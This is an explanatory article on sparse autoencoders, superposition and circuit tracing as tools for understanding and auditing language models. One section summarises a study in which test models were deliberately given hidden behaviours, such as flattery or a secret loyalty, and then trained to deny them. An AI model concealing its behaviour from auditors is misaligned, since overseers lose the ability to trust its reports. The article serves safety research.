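# Sparse autoencoder features and circuit tracing as ways to understand and audit language models

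## What is inside a language model, and why is it hard to read?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Its developers write the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. A model can work very well without anyone understanding its weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, after training, what the weights compute. Two of their main methods are sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of active concepts, and circuit tracing, which follows the steps a model takes to reach one answer. The work is appealing partly for safety reasons, because a developer who could read a model's workings might catch unwanted behaviour that its answers do not show.

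*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes understanding a model as reverse engineering. Researchers break the model into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. The obvious parts of a language model are its layers, attention heads and neurons, but according to the paper, these do not line up well with separate functions.

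### One token's path

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the input "The capital of France is", the last token is "is". The model looks this token up in a table to get a list of numbers. Such a list, for one token at one layer, is called an activation vector. It has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The list from the table is the starting value of the residual stream, an activation vector that each layer reads and adds to. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original list and everything the layers have added so far.

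Attention layers alternate with MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers. An attention layer moves information between tokens, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every token up to the current one, reads some information from each, and adds the weighted mix to the current token's residual stream. This is how information about "France" reaches the position of "is". Elhage and colleagues observe that a transformer with no layers could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

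An MLP layer works on one token at a time, and its hidden units are the model's neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream and passes it through a non-linear function. This is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is a single number called the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

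After the last layer, a final step called the unembedding turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the model has worked correctly, "Paris" gets a high score. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, each with an attention step and an MLP step.

### Directions and features

Researchers can inspect every number along this path, but it is hard to say what the numbers mean. It helps to think of them geometrically. An activation vector with two entries is an arrow on a sheet of paper. One with thousands of entries is an arrow in a space nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

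A direction is an arrow of length one. The dot product measures how far an activation vector extends along a direction, and is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The dot product of the vector (3, 4) with the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 5, the vector's whole length, because the two point the same way. Its dot product with the direction (−0.8, 0.6) is 0, because the two are perpendicular. A neuron computes the same sum, up to scale. Its input weights define a direction, and it fires when the residual stream lies far enough along that direction.

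A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that researchers think the model represents, usually as a direction in activation space. For example, a feature could be "this text is a question" or "this text is about dogs". The term has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions without committing to any.

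That features are directions is a hypothesis, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation vector is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, each w is a direction and each f a strength. Only this last step has to be simple; working out whether a text is a question may take many layers of non-linear computation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that the vector is such a sum. The second is that a later layer or a researcher can recover each strength by taking the dot product of x with a suitable vector.

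Several findings support the claim that some concepts are linear, meaning that a model represents them as directions in its activations. The oldest evidence comes from word vectors, where taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Researchers have since read many properties, such as sentiment, out of models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activation vectors with labelled examples. They have also changed what models write by adding a direction to the activations. The stronger claim that every concept is linear has known counterexamples in some models, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

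### Neurons with unrelated jobs

If features are directions, we still need to find out which directions they are. The individual entries of the residual stream don't help, because someone could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have a model that behaved identically with entirely different numbers in it. Neurons are more promising, since the non-linear function acts on each one separately, which makes it more likely that a single neuron is meaningful by itself. Ideally, neurons would be monosemantic, with each responding to one concept.

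Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A member of the team rated how well a person could explain a sample of neurons and of directions found by a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored zero, meaning that the rater could not even guess what it stood for.

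The same year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) took up the question on a larger scale in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a model from 2019, and scored each explanation by how well it predicted when the neuron fired. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work. Even by a looser standard, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* counts only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, whose explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in their activity.

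These figures depend on the explainer as well as the neurons. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons might represent single concepts that people have no word for. Both models were also small, even for 2023. Still, the results led much of the field to turn from neurons to other directions in activation space.

### Superposition

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This would make up for a shortage of dimensions in the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and every layer writes to the same stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* gives the example of a 50-layer model, where by the halfway point 100 neurons have written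 to the stream for each of its dimensions.

A simple example is a model that represents three features, "French", "dog" and "question", in two dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the three features cannot all be perpendicular. The model can instead space them evenly, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which gives each pair a dot product of −0.5. It stores a text by multiplying each direction by the strength of its feature and adding the results. It reads each feature back by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

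| Active features, each at strength 1 | Stored vector | Dot products (French, dog, question) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the reading is exact, because the overlap produces only negative numbers, which the ReLU sets to zero. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading by half its own strength, an effect called interference. A feature less than half as strong as the other therefore disappears from the reading. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and leave the same vector as a text with none of them, so no method of reading could tell the two cases apart, as Shi and colleagues note.

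So the scheme works only if features are seldom active at the same time. Suppose each of the three is active on half of all tokens, independently of the others. Then two or more are active together on half of all tokens, and the readings are unreliable. If each is active on one token in a hundred, two or more are active together on only about three tokens in ten thousand. Most properties of text, such as being about dogs, are sparse in this sense, meaning that they apply to only a small share of what people write.

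Networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five invented features into two numbers and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it kept more than two, in overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never kept more than two, however sparse the features were.

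Real models have far more dimensions, and the number of overlapping directions they can hold grows very fast with dimension. Garg and colleagues suppose that at most k of m features are active at once. If every pair of directions is close enough to perpendicular that one feature changes another's reading by less than 1/k of the tolerable error, the combined error from k features stays within the limit. The number of dimensions this takes grows with k² times the logarithm of m, so for a fixed k, doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of features that fit. They also prove that no arrangement can do much better if the reading has to be linear. A more elaborate decoder can manage with dimensions that grow only in proportion to k, again with a logarithmic factor. The toy case shows why, since a decoder designed for at most two active features could recover "French" and "dog" at full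 strength from (0.5, 0.87), because no other pair produces that vector.

These proofs show what a model could store, but they don't establish whether large language models do store features this way. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own toy networks that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition is present either. If two features lie on perpendicular directions, each with its own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions still do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues show another way polysemantic neurons can arise, using a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token for A correctly and has to guess among the other three,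 for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though no directions are packed together.

Researchers dispute whether superposition explains much in real networks. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence, while Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still take superposition as their starting point. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the units worth studying are the overlapping directions. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to find these directions.

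### Circuits and audits

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, so researchers also look for circuits. A circuit is a set of model components or features, along with the connections among them, that produces a particular behaviour. One well-known circuit lets a model continue a repeated phrase. An attention head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A head in a later layer uses those marks to find where the current token appeared earlier and copies the token that followed it.

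An alignment audit is an investigation into whether a model has unwanted behaviours or objectives, and why. Auditors can work black-box, with access only to the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box, with access to its internals as well.

The simplest way to audit a model is to ask it about its behaviour, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. The team built 56 test models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. At first the models often admitted the behaviour when asked. The team then collected prompts that drew out confessions, rewrote the replies to remove the confessions, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. The models then confessed much less often but kept the behaviours. The experiment shows that training can make what a model says about itself differ from how it behaves. It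 isn't evidence that ordinary models hide anything, because the team deliberately trained these models to conceal their behaviour.

An auditor can find some problems by watching how a model behaves. Flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, but a loyalty that affects only certain topics may go unnoticed until someone raises one of them. A model can also give an acceptable answer for bad reasons. OpenAI said it studied neurons partly because outputs alone might not reveal whether a model relies on a biased rule of thumb or is being deceptive.

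## How does a sparse autoencoder turn activations into features?

If the superposition hypothesis is right, an activation vector mixes a few overlapping feature directions at different strengths. Researchers can record the vector, but they don't know the directions or the strengths. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates both. It is a separate, much simpler network that researchers train on activation vectors recorded from a language model. Training it does not change the language model's weights.

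An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer, which is the part that interests researchers. In an SAE, this layer has many more units than the activation vector has entries, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any one token. The units are called latents, and the whole set is called the dictionary. Early papers called the units "features", but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prefer "latents" because a unit that an SAE has learned may not correspond to any feature of the model.

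### The equations

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from those numbers. For an activation vector x, the standard version computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder first subtracts b_dec, a fixed vector that stands for a typical activation, leaving what is particular to this token. Each row of the matrix W_enc is a direction, and the encoder takes the dot product of the remainder with every row. It then adds b_enc, which holds one constant per latent. A negative constant acts as a threshold that the dot product must exceed before the latent fires. Finally, the ReLU sets negative values to zero, producing f, a long list of latent activations that are mostly zero.

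The columns of W_dec are also directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, one for each latent. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's activation, sums the results and adds b_dec back. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, which has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis. A latent's "direction" usually means its decoder column.

Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

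loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations. The constant λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Some later designs control the number of active latents by other means, such as keeping only the k largest activations.

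An SAE could cut the penalty in half without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder column, and it could repeat this indefinitely. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevented this by giving every column a length of one, as did Bricken and colleagues. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its column, so that shrinking an activation and lengthening its column to match doesn't lower the penalty.

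### A worked example

Suppose an SAE has learned the three feature directions from the earlier example as its decoder columns: d₁ = (1, 0) for "French", d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) for "dog" and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) for "question". Its encoder uses the same directions, and its biases are zero.

For a text that is French at strength 3, x = 3d₁. The dot products are 3, −1.5 and −1.5, so the ReLU gives the code (3, 0, 0). The decoder then returns 3d₁, which reconstructs x exactly.

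Other codes would reconstruct this vector just as well. The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three activations by the same amount doesn't change the reconstruction. For example, (4, 1, 1) also decodes to 3d₁. Its penalty is 6λ, though, compared with 3λ for (3, 0, 0), so (3, 0, 0) has the lower loss.

The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. With λ = 0.2, the code (3, 0, 0) has a loss of 0.6. The code (2.9, 0, 0) has a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.58, for a total loss of 0.59, so training favours the smaller activation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes this bias.

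A French text about dogs has the activation x = 2d₁ + 2d₂. Because of interference, the dot products are 1, 1 and −2, so the code is (1, 1, 0). The decoder returns d₁ + d₂, which is half of x, because the encoder activated the right latents at half the correct strength.

A better encoder could fix this case, because its rows do not have to equal the decoder's columns. The row for "French" could be made perpendicular to d₂ while keeping a dot product of 1 with d₁. The "French" latent would then correctly have a value of 2, whether or not the text was about dogs. But because the three directions add up to zero, the row's dot products with them must also add up to zero, so its dot product with d₃ would be −1. In a French text that was also a question, the contributions from d₁ and d₃ would cancel and the "French" latent would be zero. The change therefore helps only if French texts are more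 often about dogs than they are questions.

Bricken and colleagues found that trained SAEs make such adjustments. When several latents had similar decoder columns, their encoder rows pointed in directions that were further apart, which reduced confusion among the latents. Cunningham and colleagues had instead forced the encoder and decoder to share one set of directions, which halves the memory needed and gives each latent a single direction.

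More powerful methods could recover the code (2, 2, 0) exactly. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because it can handle billions of examples, and partly because they worried that stronger methods might find features in the activations that the model itself could not access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

### Training on a real model

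Researchers start by choosing where in the model to record activations. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They chose it because the stream has fewer entries than an MLP layer, so training the autoencoder takes less compute, and because they expected to find abstract concepts in the middle of the model. Gao and colleagues recorded GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through, where they expected it to be rich in features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

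The next step is to collect activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and kept the vectors for 250 tokens from each. They shuffled the 10 billion vectors so that every training batch mixed many kinds of text, and trained the SAE on about 8 billion of them. More data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret. The SAE never receives the text itself or a list of concepts to look for.

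Some latents stop firing altogether during training. These "dead" latents waste computing power and leave the dictionary with fewer usable latents than its size suggests. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of the latents were dead in their dictionary of one million, 35 per cent in that of four million, and 65 per cent in that of 34 million.

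Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by periodically resetting them to point towards activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Only 7 per cent of the 16 million latents in their largest dictionary were dead.

A low loss doesn't show that the latents mean anything. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE had worked and did not find one. They relied on several signs together, including how often latents fired and whether people could make sense of them.

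### Labelling and testing latents

Training gives each latent a direction but does not label it. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers run the model and the SAE over a large body of text and read the passages where the latent is most active. If those passages all contain DNA sequences, "DNA" is a reasonable first label.

Reading only the examples that activate a latent most strongly can be misleading, because many polysemantic neurons also look monosemantic when judged that way. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled examples from the whole range of activation. One of their latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fired. Arabic script made up 25 per cent of the tokens where the latent was barely active and 98 per cent of those where it was strongly active.

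Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), the labelling model reads 40 short passages, each with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and describes what the passages have in common. The team put the cost at $200 per million latents using the open model Llama 3.1 70B. These labels were about as good as human-written ones.

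A label is a hypothesis about when the latent will fire, so the natural test is to see whether it predicts activity on new text. There are several ways to do this:

- In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons, a second model sees only the label and guesses the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true values.
- In detection, the second model decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage.
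- In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. Fuzzing scores correlated best with human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

The choice of examples affects both the labels and the scores. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on a latent's strongest activations were precise but failed on weaker ones, while labels based on the whole range were sometimes too vague. A test can miss such faults if it seldom checks passages where the latent should be inactive. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high simulation score, although it wrongly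 predicts that the latent will fire wherever the word appears. Newer systems try to catch such errors by revising the label. For example, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that propose, test and refine labels in a loop.

All of these scores concern what makes a latent fire. To learn what a latent does to the model's output, researchers intervene. They set latent i to a chosen value c by replacing the activation vector x with

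x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

and then let the rest of the model run as usual. Everything else in the vector stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Setting c to zero removes the latent's contribution, which researchers call ablation. Setting it high is a form of steering. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held latents at high values, the model generated text that fitted their labels.

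Templeton and colleagues used both kinds of test on a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so they concluded that it represented errors in code. When they steered it to a high value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they steered it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

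### The founding studies

Four studies, all from 2023 and 2024, took the method from very small models to commercial ones.

| Study | Model | Where it recorded activations | Dictionary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Mainly the residual stream | Twice the length of the activation vector in the main labelling test |
| Bricken and colleagues | A one-layer transformer | 512 MLP neurons | 4,096 in the main analysis, up to 131,072 |
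| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | Residual stream, later layers | Up to 16 million |

Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with individual entries of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. Automated labels predicted the latents' activity better than that of any of the alternatives, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. The latents' scores were also modest. For the first five latents in one layer, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

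The same team tested whether they could use latents to find the cause of a particular answer. They had the model complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They also ran it on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", saved the latents' activations, and copied some of them into a run on the original sentence. Copying a few latents moved the model's predictions towards those for the altered sentence. When they used principal components instead, they had to make more changes to get equally close.

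Bricken and colleagues made the most detailed case that latents are easier to understand than neurons. In a blind rating, the median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and zero for neurons. They also gave Claude the label of a latent or neuron and asked whether it would make a given token more likely to come next. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

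These results came from tiny models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on large ones. Templeton and colleagues showed that it could produce readable latents in a model the public was using. Their best-known example responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and weaker ones were on things such as other bridges and tourist attractions. It also activated on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on activations from text. When they held the latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

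They also checked whether their latents simply duplicated individual neurons. In a sample from the one-million-latent dictionary, 82 per cent of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

Gao and colleagues trained their largest GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens and found that bigger dictionaries generally did better on their measures of quality. But the SAE's reconstruction still lost information. When it replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

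### Open collections

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot record their activations or repeat these studies. Training good SAEs is also expensive. Much of the later work therefore uses SAEs that companies have trained on open models and released.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models of five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three points in every layer, with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents each, and SAEs with up to a million latents for four layers of each model. Each SAE has a second version adapted to the chat model. The collection also includes transcoders, which imitate what an MLP layer computes and are useful for tracing circuits. The team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like SAEs, even as it releases more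 of them.

Alibaba has released a similar collection for its own models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 latents. Anyone can browse these latents and search their labels on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page.

### Three claims about a latent

People can easily confuse three claims about a latent: that it has a readable label, that it matches something the model represents, and that the model uses it.

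A latent can have a readable label even when the model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues scrambled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on its activations. Many of the SAE's latents were easy to label because each fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", but these labels only described the input text. The other latents fired on odd subsets of code or mathematical writing that the team could not interpret. They concluded that the richer latents from the trained model reflected something that model had learned.

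Even in a trained model, a latent with a clear label may not match a feature of the model. In the worked example, the model stores the French text about dogs as 2d₁ + 2d₂. A correct code uses two latents at strength 2, for a penalty of 4λ. But the vector has a length of only 2, so an SAE with a spare latent pointing along (0.5, 0.87) could reconstruct it with that latent alone, for a penalty of 2λ. People could easily label that latent "French text about dogs", but the model only has separate features for "French" and "dog". Bricken and colleagues raised the same possibility about real latents, such as one for the word "the" in physics texts. They thought the sparsity penalty might be merging separate features, but also that it might be useful for the model to represent some combinations directly.

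To show that a model uses a latent, researchers need to intervene on it. An SAE is trained only on activations at one point in the model, not on what later layers do with them. So if changing a latent affects the output in the way its label suggests, that is independent evidence that the model uses the direction. The size of the change affects what the intervention shows. Holding the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum shows that later layers respond to the direction in a way that fits the label. It is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on that direction when it writes about the bridge normally. Ablating a latent at its ordinary strength, as Bricken and colleagues did with Arabic, comes closer to testing that reliance.

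A latent can also have a clear effect even when the inputs that activate it are hard to label. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 that made the model produce words related to reputation, but they could not find a simple description of the texts that activated it. In their sample, latents whose labels predicted activity poorly tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe.

Shi and colleagues divide such claims more finely, into six levels, from "some decoder can read this property from the activations" to "this account predicts what the model will do under new interventions". They stress that evidence for a claim at one level does not automatically support a claim at another.

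The distinctions matter most for latents with alarming labels. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code, but warned against reading too much into their existence, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself. A latent that fires on stories about liars could be labeled "deception" and still be inactive when the model misleads someone.

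## How well do the features perform when tested?

Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against the correct ones. They rely on indirect measures, such as how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how well labels predict when its latents activate, and whether the latents help with a practical task. They also run controls by applying the same measures to networks or dictionaries that have learned little or nothing.

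### The usual measures and what they miss

The fraction of variance explained compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation vector, x̄:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. A high score does not guarantee the right latents. In the earlier example of French text about dogs, the SAE with separate latents for "French" and "dog" returned half the vector, which explains 75 per cent of the variance if the average activation is zero. An SAE with one latent for "French text about dogs" would explain all of it, although the model has no such feature.

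Loss recovered measures how much the SAE's errors harm the model's predictions. Researchers replace the activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, run the later layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They compare this with the damage from replacing the vectors with zeros. If the loss is normally 2, rises to 10 with zeros and to 2.4 with reconstructions, the SAE has recovered 95 per cent of the loss. High scores are easy to get because zeroing the activations does so much damage, and even a small shortfall can mean a large loss of ability, as it did when Gao and colleagues put reconstructions into GPT-4. Loss recovered is also an average over ordinary text, so damage to something the model rarely does would barely change the score.

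Label-prediction scores, such as fuzzing and detection, have other problems. A low score may mean that the latent is hard to interpret or that the labelling model described it badly, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that the usual procedure makes it hard to tell which. Averaging scores over latents can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an SAE in which a few uninterpretable latents do all the reconstruction, while thousands of others each fire on one particular pair of tokens. This SAE would have an excellent average score, so they recommend giving more weight to latents that fire more often.

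### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of an activation vector x that it fails to rebuild. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that, in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, linear maps could predict much of this error from the original activation vector. The maps accounted for about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its size. Large SAEs also tended to have high error on the same tokens as small ones.

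Missing latents would produce predictable errors of this kind. If an SAE has no latent for "question", its error on every question includes that direction, and a linear map can estimate how strongly from the activation. A larger dictionary can fill such gaps, and the linear part of the error did shrink as dictionaries grew. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed about the same size in the middle layers of the Gemma models when L0, the average number of latents active per token, was held fixed. It fell a little in some other layers.

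The nonlinear part also looks less like a collection of undiscovered features than the linear part does. A new SAE trained on it left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for an SAE trained on the linear part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. Yet adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so later layers do use the nonlinear part. A more powerful encoder reduced the total error but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. An auditor who reads only the latents could therefore miss whatever the model does with the nonlinear part, and a bigger dictionary may not help.

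### Tests with known features

Researchers can test an SAE against known features by inventing the features themselves. They choose a set of directions to serve as features, add a few of them together to make each artificial activation vector, and train an SAE on these vectors.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, packed 3,200 features, each a random direction, into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. In one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent close to them. The task was possible, because the fourth design, TopK, which keeps the same number of latents active on every input, found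 99.9 per cent of the features.

The team then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found only 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

The features in that experiment were independent, which is unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 features with correlations and hierarchies among them, so that a feature like "golden retriever" could be active only when "dog" was. It treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best and gave it an F1 score, which is high only if the latent fires on most occurrences of the feature and on little else. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, which were trained on the true labels, averaged 0.974.

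The SAEs that did best were Matryoshka SAEs, which must reconstruct each vector several times using nested portions of the dictionary. They explained relatively little variance. Matching pursuit SAEs, which use a stronger encoder that picks latents one at a time, explained the most variance but were poor detectors. When the researchers made the features overlap more, these SAEs explained even more variance and detected features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the stronger encoder was exploiting accidental overlaps. Bricken and colleagues had a related worry when they chose a simple encoder.

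Both experiments favored SAEs in one respect, because every artificial feature was a direction, while some features of real models may not be directions.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers can test a measure on real activations by checking whether it drops when the model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues had found easy-to-label latents in a one-layer transformer with scrambled weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the weights, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE and score the labels by fuzzing.

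In small models, latents from the trained network scored higher than those from the random ones, but in larger models the scores were similar. In another test, the trained model received a fresh random vector in place of each token's usual one, so "dog" had a different vector each time it appeared. Label scores then fell to about chance.

This last control helps explain why latents from a random network can get good scores. In a random network with a fixed token table, every "dog" token starts as the same vector, and the random layers preserve much of what distinguishes it from other tokens. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires on "dog" and gets an accurate label, but the label describes only the input text. So a high average score for a trained model is weak evidence that the SAE has found what the model learned.

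The latents of trained models are less trivial than those of random networks, but label scores alone do not capture the difference. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract, while in random networks most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

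Korznikov and colleagues left the language model, Gemma 2 2B, intact and trained three partly randomised SAEs on it. One had a fixed random decoder, one had a fixed random encoder, and one had decoder directions that had to stay close to their random starting points. The third nearly matched an ordinary SAE. It explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary SAE, and its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It did at least as well at causal editing, a test in which researchers copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

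That version had more freedom than "close to random" suggests. Each direction had to keep a dot product of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a dot product of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about 0.02. The versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse. They explained only 58 and 60 per cent of the variance and scored about 0.6 on causal editing, where an ordinary SAE scored about 0.73.

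The scores were closer in a probing test, where researchers pick the single latent that best separates two kinds of text. The SAE with a random encoder had an accuracy of 0.65 and the ordinary SAE 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Among more than 70,000 latents, a few will match almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures and do not conclude that SAEs are useless.

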